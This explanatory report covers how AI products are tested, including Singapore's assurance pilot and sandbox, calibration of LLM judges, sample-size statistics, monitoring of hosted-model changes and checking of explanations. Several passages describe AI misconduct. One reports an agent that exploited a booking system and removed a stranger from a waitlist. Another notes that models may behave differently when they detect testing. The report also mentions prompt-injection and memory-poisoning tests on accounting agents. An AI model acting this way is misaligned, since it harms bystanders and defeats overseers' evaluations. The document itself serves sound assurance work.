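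The most common difficulty was finding or generating relevant test data, which affected 13 of the 17 pairs. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical patient records, needed experts to relabel them before it could use them in automated tests. Five pairs had slow or unreliable access to the product, and five faced confidentiality, privacy or security constraints. Four lacked detailed logs of the steps inside the application, and four struggled to get enough of the experts' time. In three cases, the application gave different responses to the same input, so the results were hard to repeat.

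Most testers used a few hundred test cases, enough to reveal common faults but not to rule out rare ones. Two firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, used tens or even hundreds of thousands. The AI Verify Foundation's *Test Implementation* attributes the small numbers of cases to the time the pairs spent deciding what to test and how. Many engagements took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours.

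### Marking the answers

A person or an automated method then has to judge whether each output is acceptable. The main options are human experts, fixed rules, statistical measures of text similarity, and other AI models. Human review and LLM judges were the most common in the pilot, with 13 or 14 applications using each. About half the pairs used fixed rules, mostly where the application had to extract particular facts from a document.

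An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's outputs. For the hospital's chatbot, the tester might give the judge a patient's question, the chatbot's answer, the approved leaflet and an instruction to fail any answer that omits a listed drug interaction. The judge returns a pass or a fail, ideally with a reason. It can mark thousands of answers in the time a pharmacist takes to mark fifty. It can also assess qualities that are hard to write rules for, such as tone or the completeness of a summary, and the deployer can keep using it after launch.

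A judge's marks aren't reliable enough to accept without checking. They depend on how the tester words the instructions, and finding good wording takes trial and error. It's often hard to tell why the judge reached a verdict, especially in unusual cases. A judge from the same model family as the product may favour the product's answers or share its blind spots. Leigh Bates of PwC, writing for the AI Verify Foundation, describes such bias as a risk but says PwC had not observed it in its own assessments.

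Testers address these problems through human calibration, which means checking the judge against experts. Pharmacists would mark a sample of the chatbot's answers, preferably without seeing the judge's marks. The tester would compare the two sets of marks, read the answers where they disagree and revise the judge's instructions. The tester should then repeat the comparison on new answers, because the revised instructions may work only on the old ones.

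The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. If 95% of the chatbot's answers are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the pharmacists 95% of the time and catch no bad answers. The tester needs to know how many of the bad answers the judge caught, and can then correct the product's score for the judge's errors. Shahul E.S., a co-founder of the evaluation firm Ragas, also advises reviewers to write down why an answer failed. A "fail" with no explanation does little to help anyone improve the judge.

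Calibration still takes a lot of expert time, and the foundation found that organisations underestimate how much. A deployer that buys an automated evaluation to save its clinicians time may be surprised by how often the tester needs them.

### The medical report summariser at Changi General Hospital

The clearest example of good test design in the pilot comes from Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore. Its application reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return for surveillance. The recommendation is supposed to follow American clinical guidelines. The hospital hoped to eventually use the application without a person checking every case.

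The hospital had been marking the summaries with an open-source quality score, but it wasn't sure that the score matched expert judgement. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the hospital worked with SoftServe, a consulting firm, on a more precise measure. They used about 100 anonymised historical reports for which experts had supplied the right answers.

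The obvious test compares the application's final recommendation with the expert's. SoftServe added two tests of the steps between the report and the recommendation. One compared the extracted facts with the expert's. The other used a Python script to apply the guidelines' decision rules to the extracted facts, and checked whether the application's recommendation matched the script's.

These tests reveal different faults:

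| What the application does wrong | Recommendation against expert's | Facts against expert's | Recommendation against rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a fact that changes the recommendation | Reveals it | Reveals it | Misses it |
| Misreads a fact that makes no difference this time | Misses it | Reveals it | Misses it |
| Reads the facts correctly but misapplies the guidelines | Reveals it | Misses it | Reveals it |
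| Misreads a fact and misapplies the guidelines, and the errors cancel out | Misses it | Reveals it | Reveals it |

SoftServe found real cases of the second row, in which the application got a fact wrong but its recommendation still matched the expert's. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. For instance, if one large polyp is enough to bring a patient back early, the application can miscount the small ones and still give the right date. A tester who looked only at recommendations would have marked these cases as successes, even though the same kind of error might produce the wrong date for the next patient.

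The tests inside the pipeline also help developers find what to fix. If the polyp count is wrong, they know to work on the extraction step, but they can learn little from a wrong date about which step failed. A script could mark these two tests by comparing numbers and applying rules, so they needed no LLM judge.

The tests also had faults. SoftServe's script did not cover some unusual cases in the guidelines, so a mismatch could mean that the script was wrong rather than the application. SoftServe also planned to check the experts' reference answers against the guidelines, but did not do so during the pilot. The hospital had to change its prompt to make the application list the eight facts in a format the script could read, so the tested version differed slightly from the one clinicians had been using. This was probably harmless, but small changes to a prompt can affect an LLM's output.

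The exercise took about 30 hours. The case study acknowledges that 100 reports cannot capture the variety of real ones, and raises the possibility of validating 1,000. Finding out how the application fails seems well worth 30 hours, but the exercise is a much less convincing reason to stop checking the recommendations.

### What the pilot cannot show

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. The pilot therefore documents how firms test AI products, but not how many products failed, how badly, or whether the tests found the faults that users later encountered. For example, it reports that 15 of 17 applications were tested for inaccuracy, but not how many turned out to be inaccurate.

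This was probably a sensible trade. Few banks or hospitals would have volunteered if a government agency could read about their failures. But the participants, as volunteers, are likely to be more careful than the average deployer. Their testers could also spend longer on design than a hurried client would normally allow.

The pilot also does not show whether two testers would reach the same conclusion about the same product. Two firms tested the airport's chatbot, but PRISM Eval attacked it while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary and unusual travellers. *What's next?* reports that participants later told the AI Verify Foundation they wanted standards under which different testers would get the same result for the same system, which suggests they did not think this was already the case.

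### The sandbox and its first agents

In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It connects deployers with testers and can introduce regulators as observers, but it does not provide a software environment for the tests or regulatory approval. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each engagement lasts at most three months and ends in a published case study. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants must describe their risks, methods, difficulties and effort, but the results stay confidential.

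By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That figure apparently includes the pilot's 17, since the foundation presented 13 new case studies. One of the new applications is a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. Some of the others act much more independently than most of those in the pilot.

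Earlybird, an accounting company, uses several agents to read invoices and receipts, write entries in a ledger and match them with bank payments. The system remembers past matches so that it can skip the analysis when it recognises a pattern. This saves time, but one bad match could affect later accounts. Its tester, Knovel Engineering, therefore tested whether a manipulated document could influence how the system handled later ones. It also blurred and rotated some documents and hid malicious instructions in others. The work covered about 100 documents and took 25 days of Knovel's time and three of Earlybird's.

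The AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* gives some findings, which is more than the rules require. It reports that the agents worked reliably under realistic conditions and that isolated attacks did not spread beyond the document that carried them, but for the memory it reports only that further testing "highlighted the importance of" validation controls and human oversight. A customer can't tell from this whether any attack on the memory succeeded.

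The other case is SAVOS, a recruitment product from impress.ai that scores résumés and interviews candidates by chat. The interviewer chooses its own follow-up questions and works without a human in the loop. Asenion tested it with hostile prompts and used an LLM judge whose verdicts human reviewers could override.

For each type of risk, Asenion stopped as soon as one attack succeeded. If none did, it continued until it had 95% confidence that the failure rate was no more than 1%. A summary of the same case instead gives a margin of error of ±2%, which is a different claim. Stopping at the first success makes sense when a single failure is unacceptable, and it saves money. But the client doesn't get a failure rate, so it can't tell a product that fails once in 200 attempts from one that fails half the time.

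SAVOS was also hard to test because each reply depends on the conversation so far, and testers could reach the interviewer only by logging in to a session. Asenion and impress.ai had to write extra code to run and restart conversations consistently. The AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* puts the effort at about 100 hours for impress.ai and 120 for Asenion, over four months. If these two cases are typical, agents take considerably more work to test than the chatbots and summarisers of 2025.

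### The starter kits

IMDA has also turned the experience into voluntary guidance. Its 2025 draft covered four risks, and the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026) covers five: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Each organisation has to set its own pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool, for example, needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry bot.

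The kit distinguishes output testing, which checks only what the application produces, from component testing, which examines its parts. IMDA recommends component testing particularly when the outputs are disappointing. That is reasonable for most products, but correct outputs can hide faults, as with the Changi summariser, which based some of its right answers on wrong facts. For high-stakes products, testers should examine the components even when the outputs seem fine.

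The January kit left agents for later, and IMDA launched a separate kit for them on 14 October 2026 after consulting more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the new kit's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The main change is that testers should examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as the final result. They check which tools it used, what information it looked at, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

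In *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, Chee (2026) reported an incident in Australia in which a user asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the agent had improved its user's chances of a place could have counted this as a success. A similar test could also pass a hospital agent that got a patient an earlier appointment by cancelling another patient's.

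On the same day, IMDA named the first five testing firms to gain accreditation from the AI Verify Foundation: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five took part in the pilot. The accreditation lasts a year and covers specific skills, so buyers should check that a firm's accreditation includes the kind of system they want tested.

### What these evaluations usually leave out

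Evaluations that last a few weeks tend to leave the same gaps, even when they are well designed. A buyer can use this list of gaps to question a report or to decide what to monitor after launch.

- Rare events. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will probably not turn up in a few hundred tests. Simulation helps, but mostly with the kinds of unusual case that someone has thought of.
- Long use. Testers like to restart a product before each case because it makes the results easier to compare. Problems that build up over months, whether in an agent's memory or in its users' habits, have little chance to appear.
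- Interaction with staff and other systems. Marking a summariser's output doesn't reveal whether a tired doctor would notice a mistake in it. Tests on a separate copy may also miss faults that arise only when the product exchanges data with the hospital's real records.
- Harm to people who are not users. The person who lost a place on the gym waitlist had never asked the agent for anything. Tests built from users' requests, and marked by whether the user got a good answer, can easily overlook such people.
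- Later versions. The results belong to the version that the tester examined. A new model, prompt or document store can introduce faults that were not there to find.

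## How much can a limited set of tests show, and for how long?

Buyers can use old and mostly simple statistics to work out how much a few hundred tests can show and to check the figures in a report. It's harder to say how long those figures stay true, because a product can change within weeks of a test.

### The margin around a pass rate

Suppose a testing firm puts 300 unrelated questions to the hospital's chatbot, and the chatbot answers 270 of them acceptably. The pass rate is 90%, but another 300 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For pass/fail tests, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the pass rate and n is the number of cases. In this example, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives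 a 95% margin of error of 3.4 points, so the true pass rate is plausibly between about 87% and 93%. If the firm repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The margin of error matters most when the score is near the pass mark. If the contract requires a 90% pass rate and the chatbot scores exactly 90%, the hospital has almost no evidence of whether the true rate is above or below 90%. The chatbot would need to score about 93% on 300 questions for the hospital to be reasonably confident that it meets the standard.

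Comparisons between products are also less conclusive than they look. If a rival chatbot scores 93% on a different 300 questions, the 3-point gap is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 4.5 points. Miller recommends putting the same questions to both products and comparing the answers question by question. This usually narrows the margin, because products tend to get the same questions wrong. Adding test cases also narrows it, but halving it takes four times as many. A margin of one point around a 90% pass rate would take about 3,500 cases.

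The simple formula is also unreliable in small tests. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), ranges meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. If a product passes 20 out of 20 tests, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the tests had shown the product to be perfect. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, an alternative formula from 1927. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 270 passes out of 300, it barely differs from the simple formula's range.

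### When nothing fails

Now suppose the tester looks for dangerous doses and finds none in 300 answers. The chatbot could still give a dangerous dose about 1% of the time. If it does so with probability p on each question, the chance that it gives none in 300 answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. Over a million uses, a 1% failure rate means about 10,000 dangerous answers.

The 1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but 300 clean answers can't show which. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact limit for small medical trials as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of cases and α is the accepted chance of error, here 5%. Dividing three by n gives a good approximation, known as the "rule of three".

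Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to their methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. This is a problem for many AI tests. If only 30 of the 300 questions were about children, finding no failures is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% on those questions.

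Turning the formula around gives the number of cases the tester needs in order to have a given chance of seeing at least one failure:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate)

| True failure rate | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88 |
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 9,200 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 92,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 921,000 |

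By this formula, a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot underestimates how many prompts are needed to catch a rare failure. In it, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. That many prompts would give only about a 63% chance of catching it. A tester would need about 30,000 for 95% confidence and about 92,000 for 99.99%. The mistake may come from using the average, since a 0.01% failure turns up on average once in 10,000 prompts. The correct numbers strengthen Mohiuddin's broader argument that brute-force testing for rare failures is impractical.

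By the same arithmetic, meeting Asenion's target for the recruitment agent SAVOS (95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%) takes 299 failed attacks in a row for each type of risk. If one attack in 300 succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to about 1.6%. If the vendor then fixed the fault, the tester would have to start the count again, because the earlier attacks were on a different version.

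### Correcting for an imperfect judge

These calculations treat every mark as correct, but LLM judges make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and fails 50 of them, or 5%. Pharmacists check the judge on a separate sample. They find that it catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly fails 3% of good ones. If the true failure rate is t, the judge should fail a share of answers equal to 0.80t + 0.03(1 − t). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for t gives:

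t = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 2.6%

About 26 of the 1,000 answers are therefore bad. The judge catches 21 of them, misses five and wrongly fails 29 good answers. More than half of the failures it reports are false alarms, and the raw failure rate is nearly twice the true one. The judge can also understate the failure rate. If the chatbot really failed 40% of the time, the same judge would report only about 34%.

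Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. That uncertainty can be very large for a product that rarely fails. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a corrected failure rate of about 5%, and a false-alarm rate of 5% would give zero. If the pharmacists had checked the judge on 100 good and 100 bad answers, the paper's formula would give a 95% range from zero to about 7%. With 1,000 good answers instead of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 0.5% to 5%.

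The judge may not be worth using at all. If the pharmacists had marked 200 randomly chosen chatbot answers without it, the margin would have been only about two points either way. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI replies is better, and none gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. The strongest came close, however, and on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even a fairly small model was good enough. Better judges will presumably be worth using on more tasks. An assessor can also use a judge to find bad answers for people to read, even when its overall score is imprecise.

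The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. It divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, 0.77 in the example, so a gap of 0.2 would multiply any calibration error by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also found that an assessor can't safely calibrate a judge on one model and reuse the result for another. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a gap of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same calibration for both models on those questions could rank the worse one above the better one with high confidence. The hospital's assessor should therefore recalibrate the judge when the vendor changes the underlying model, even if the judge and the questions stay the same.

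### Why related cases count for less

All the sample sizes so far assume independent cases. Testers often generate cases in families, for instance by writing 30 question templates and filling each with ten different medicines. If the chatbot misunderstands one template, it will probably fail most of the ten questions made from it. The tester therefore learns much less from these 300 questions than from 300 unrelated ones.

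Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, usually between 0 and 1. With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 questions then give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the margin of error around a 90% pass rate grows from 3.4 percentage points to about 8.

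Qiu (2026) measured how much test scores vary with the number of templates used to make the problems, using school mathematics problems, in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. When a test used 100 problems from 100 templates, its score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. A tester who ignored the templates would have reported almost the same margin of error in both cases, and the 95% ranges calculated this way from ten templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

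The effect is sometimes smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, results from the same project were only weakly related. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 picked at random. Qiu also found that results from a few earlier systems were enough to predict this loss of information for a typical new one, so an assessor with past results for similar products can allow for it when planning tests.

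Test counts in commercial reports are hard to interpret unless the reader knows where the cases came from. "Thousands of adversarial prompts" could mean thousands of distinct ideas or a few dozen ideas, each worded many ways. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups of related questions alongside the number of questions.

Similarly, asking the same question repeatedly shows how consistently the chatbot answers that question, but reveals little about other questions. It does help to find intermittent faults, which one attempt per question could easily miss. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) points out that a model that usually answers safely can still fail occasionally on the same input, and that such failures add up with heavy use.

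### Do the tests resemble real use?

The formulas also assume that the tester drew the cases at random from the uses that matter. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across the population of similar questions. Accuracy across the population is more uncertain because the tester could have drawn a different set. Even that estimate covers only questions like those in the test, and patients may ask other kinds.

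If the mix of questions in a test differs from the mix in real use, the measured failure rate can be far off. Suppose the chatbot fails on 1% of questions about adults and 20% of questions about children. In a test with 5% children's questions, the overall failure rate is about 2%. If a quarter of real questions are about children, the rate in use is nearly 6%. A larger test with the same mix would estimate the 2% more precisely but get no closer to 6%. The assessor can fix this by reporting each group's failure rate separately and weighting the rates by each group's share of real questions, but only if the hospital has records of what patients ask. Before launch, the hospital may have to guess those shares.

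Hostile inputs are harder still, because attackers choose them rather than drawing them at random from a fixed population, and can repeat and share any attack that works. A 1% success rate in testing describes only the tester's collection of attacks. An attacker with a 1% chance on each independent attempt would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and someone who had already found a working attack would do far better. A count of failed attacks is useful evidence of how much effort a break-in takes, especially if the report includes how skilled the testers were and how long they tried. But it doesn't give the hospital a probability that a real attack will fail.

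A model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it, in which case running more tests of the same kind would not help.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some products need to be far more reliable than a few hundred cases can show. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, argue that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. A system with 99.999% reliability fails a hundredth as often, and demonstrating that by ordinary testing would take about 300,000 cases without a failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), measuring failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by simple sampling is computationally infeasible. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test.

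One approach is to extrapolate. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying if someone asks again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each test query, takes the ten highest values and extends the trend to a much larger number of queries. For misuse, 86% of its forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it leaves a buyer with a wide range. With an error of up to a factor of ten, a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true risk anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

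The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as real ones and that attackers don't adapt. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method tends to overestimate risk in typical cases, which is the safer mistake. It can underestimate risk when the test set misses a rare kind of query on which the model often fails. For the hospital, that might be a question about an unusual combination of medicines.

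A second approach makes failures happen more often, then corrects for that. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues create deliberately unsafe versions of a model, sample answers from them, and weight the results to estimate how often the original would give the same answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and could estimate chances of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They use signals from its internal activity to find half-written answers that look likely to end badly, and repeatedly shift effort towards those.

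*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a related method on a small open model, and a comment on it explains how such estimates can go wrong. Suppose researchers estimate how often a model insults people by blending it with an unsafe version. The unsafe version prefers "numbskull", while the original is more likely to say "buffoon". Blending makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation can miss much of the real risk.

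For most commercial products, these methods are less useful than their headline results make them appear. They require access to the model's output probabilities, its internal activity or modified copies of it, and an assessor of a chatbot built on a rented model often has none of these. They also estimate how often the model produces a certain kind of output, which doesn't cover faults elsewhere in the product. If a leaflet the chatbot relies on is outdated, for example, the model might repeat the same wrong dose every time. An assessor with enough access could reasonably use the new methods to decide which risks deserve more tests, or to warn that a small risk is likely to grow with use. But the methods don't yet justify telling a hospital that its whole product fails less than once in 100,000 uses.

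### What changes after the test

Even if the assessor gets all of this right, changes to the product or its surroundings can soon make the result out of date.

| What changes | Example | Would the vendor know? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company that runs the model compresses it to save money | Perhaps not |
| Prompts | The vendor asks for shorter answers, and the chatbot starts to omit warnings | Yes, if it controls its own releases |
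| Data | A new leaflet enters the document store with a table the chatbot misreads | Only if someone tracks the documents |
| Tools | The hospital replaces the booking system that the chatbot uses | Only if the hospital says so |
| Users | A children's clinic starts recommending the chatbot | Probably not without usage records |

A hosted model runs on another company's servers, and the vendor reaches it over the internet. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways such a model can change. The host may train it further, compress it, replace it with a smaller model that imitates it, or alter its standing instructions. Software and hardware updates can also affect its answers.

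Even a one-line change to an AI system can matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with modified standing instructions. Two were publicly blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. No one could have foreseen these incidents by testing the underlying model.

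The product's answers can also become wrong without the product changing. If regulators lower the maximum dose of a medicine, an answer that passed in March may be dangerous in June.

### How often do hosted models change?

Hosts often offer a fixed version of a model, which suggests to customers that it will stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues tested whether it does by monitoring 189 endpoints (addresses at which customers can query a model) from ten providers for over four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the shift was far outside an endpoint's normal variation.

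They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints run by seven of the ten providers. On average, that is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a one-year certificate could easily still be valid after the model it covers has changed. The rates varied widely. Fireworks had about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none across 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

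When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, outsiders can't be sure what happened in each case. One flag probably reflected a superficial change in how the system split text into pieces. The method also doesn't measure whether answers got better or worse. The study is good evidence that providers change models without telling customers, but it doesn't show how often a change would overturn an assessor's conclusion.

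The monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 or more for the other methods the researchers compared. Its main limit is that many hosts don't reveal the probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, revealed them. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares samples of ordinary text from different dates. Collecting enough text costs more, so the paper suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories.

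### Retesting, monitoring and expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to retest at fixed intervals, as AIUC-1 does every quarter. A change made at a random time will then go untested for about six and a half weeks on average. If the hospital's chatbot answers a million questions a year, it will give about 125,000 answers from an untested version in that time. With annual tests, it would give about 500,000.

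Retests also need to be large enough to detect a decline. If the chatbot's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a test of 300 cases will find about three failures before the increase and six after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the assessor would need about 2,300 independent cases each time. A small quarterly retest can detect a collapse in quality but gives little assurance that quality hasn't declined gradually.

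Retesting when a system changes lets the amount of testing match the risk. A new underlying model could trigger a full assessment, while a small edit to a prompt might trigger only an automatic run of the old questions. The parties must agree in advance which changes call for which tests, since a vendor that decides for itself has a reason to call most changes minor. Someone must also notice the change. The vendor should know when its own prompts and documents change, but may learn of a change in the hosted model only if it monitors the model or the host is required to give notice.

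Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap monitoring as a first check that triggers a deeper investigation. This seems sensible, because it gives the assessor a reason to retest within a day or so instead of waiting for the next quarter. But the monitoring covers only the hosted model, so it would not detect a new leaflet in the document store or a new group of patients.

To catch those, the hospital has to monitor real conversations. This largely avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests, because the cases are the real uses, but marking them is hard. On 100,000 conversations a month, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 3,000, more than a small team of pharmacists could read carefully. The pharmacists could instead read 300 random conversations a month. After a year without failures they would have 3,600 clean cases, enough to put the upper limit on the failure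 rate below 0.1%, but only if the product had stayed essentially the same. Monitoring also usually finds a dangerous answer only after a patient has seen it.

An expiry date stops a vendor from advertising a three-year-old result as current, but it would not reveal that a host had replaced the model two weeks into a one-year certificate. Brundage and colleagues' idea of retiring a finding when a key assumption fails handles this case better. The hospital would still need to learn that the finding had been retired, perhaps through a public register that showed whether the certificate was valid today and for which version.

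For the hospital's chatbot, the most useful combination is probably daily checks for model changes, a monthly review of randomly selected conversations and a new assessment after any major change. The certificate should also expire within a year, in case the checks miss something. Much less checking could be enough for a low-risk chatbot, such as one that tells visitors where to park.

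## Why is checking an explanation different from checking a prediction?

A lender's model predicts that a woman won't repay a loan, so the lender refuses her and tells her that the reason was her short credit history. The lender can check the model's predictions for the people it accepts, who either repay or default. It doesn't see what the people it refuses would have done, but it can learn something by lending to a few of them chosen at random or finding out how they fared with other lenders. With enough of these outcomes, an assessor can estimate the model's error rate, with a margin of error.

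The stated reason can't be checked against a later outcome in this way. Whether the woman repays another loan or defaults on it doesn't show whether her credit history was the reason for the model's output. That depends on how the model computed the output, which may have involved combining 200 inputs in thousands of steps, none of them labeled as the reason.

"Because of your short credit history" is also ambiguous. It could mean any of these:

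- With a longer history and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved her.
- The model refuses nearly everyone who resembles her and has a short history.
- Her history took more off her score than anything else did.

If she fell 60 points short and her short history lowered her score by 50, it may well have been the largest factor, but a longer history alone would not have got her the loan. Common explanation tools produce different kinds of claims. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a changed application that the model would have approved. The Anchors method gives a rule that covers similar applicants. LIME and SHAP both score how much each input counted for or against the applicant. LIME does this by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's decisions on nearby cases, and SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The lender has to state which claim it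 is making before an assessor can check its reason.

### Right decisions with false reasons

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from NIST, separate *decision accuracy* from *explanation accuracy*. Decision accuracy is whether the system's judgement is correct. Explanation accuracy is whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that judgement. Either can be good while the other is bad:

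| | The lender gives the real reason | The lender gives a false reason |
|---|---|---|
| She would have defaulted | The refusal was right, and she knows what to work on | The refusal was right, but she may spend two years building a credit history that won't help |
| She would have repaid | The refusal was wrong, but she can see what to challenge | The refusal was wrong, and she challenges the wrong thing |

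An assessor could therefore confirm that a credit model is right 90% of the time without learning anything about the lender's letters. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there were standard measures of decision accuracy, but that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. They also reviewed research on people and concluded that our explanations of our own judgements are largely unreliable, so handing the decision back to a loan officer wouldn't obviously help.

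### Faithful, stable or helpful?

A client who asks an assessor to "validate the explanations" could be asking whether they are faithful, stable or useful. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the decision. It is stable if similar applicants get similar explanations and a second run gives the same one. It is useful if it helps the person who receives it, for example to find a mistake or to predict what the model would do with a changed application.

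An explanation's faithfulness, stability and helpfulness each need a separate test. As Phillips and colleagues describe, researchers have tested faithfulness by removing the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measuring how much the output changes. They have tested stability by adding a little noise to the inputs and comparing the explanations. They have tested helpfulness by giving people a task with and without the explanation.

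Explanations that do well on one of stability, faithfulness and usefulness may do badly on the others. A lender that blamed a short credit history in every refusal letter would have perfectly stable explanations, even if other factors drove many of the refusals. If a model treats two nearly identical applicants differently, faithful explanations of the two decisions may also have to differ, which would make them look unstable. A printout of the whole model would be faithful but useless to most applicants. A report should state which of the three properties the assessor tested, because "validated explanations" could mean only that a focus group liked the wording.

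Faithfulness is the hardest property to check from outside, because the assessor has to compare the explanation with a model that the lender usually wants to keep secret.

### A region and a simple rule

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) show in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* how an assessor can measure part of this problem. They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions there. For the refused applicant, the region might be "people with under two years of credit history and debts above 40% of income", and the rule "refuse". Anchors produces explanations in this form, with a box as the region and a single decision as the rule. LIME and methods based on gradients (how fast the score changes as each input changes) fit this form less well, because they give a weighted sum that holds somewhere near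 the applicant without stating the region.

Three quantities then matter:

- **Local loss** is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If the model approves 8% of the people in the applicant's box, the local loss is 8%.
- **Explainability loss** is the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss at or above a threshold, γ, that the assessor chooses. With γ at 10%, the explanation above is acceptable. If 3% of applicants get unacceptable ones, the explainability loss is 3%.
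- **Locality**, λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses.

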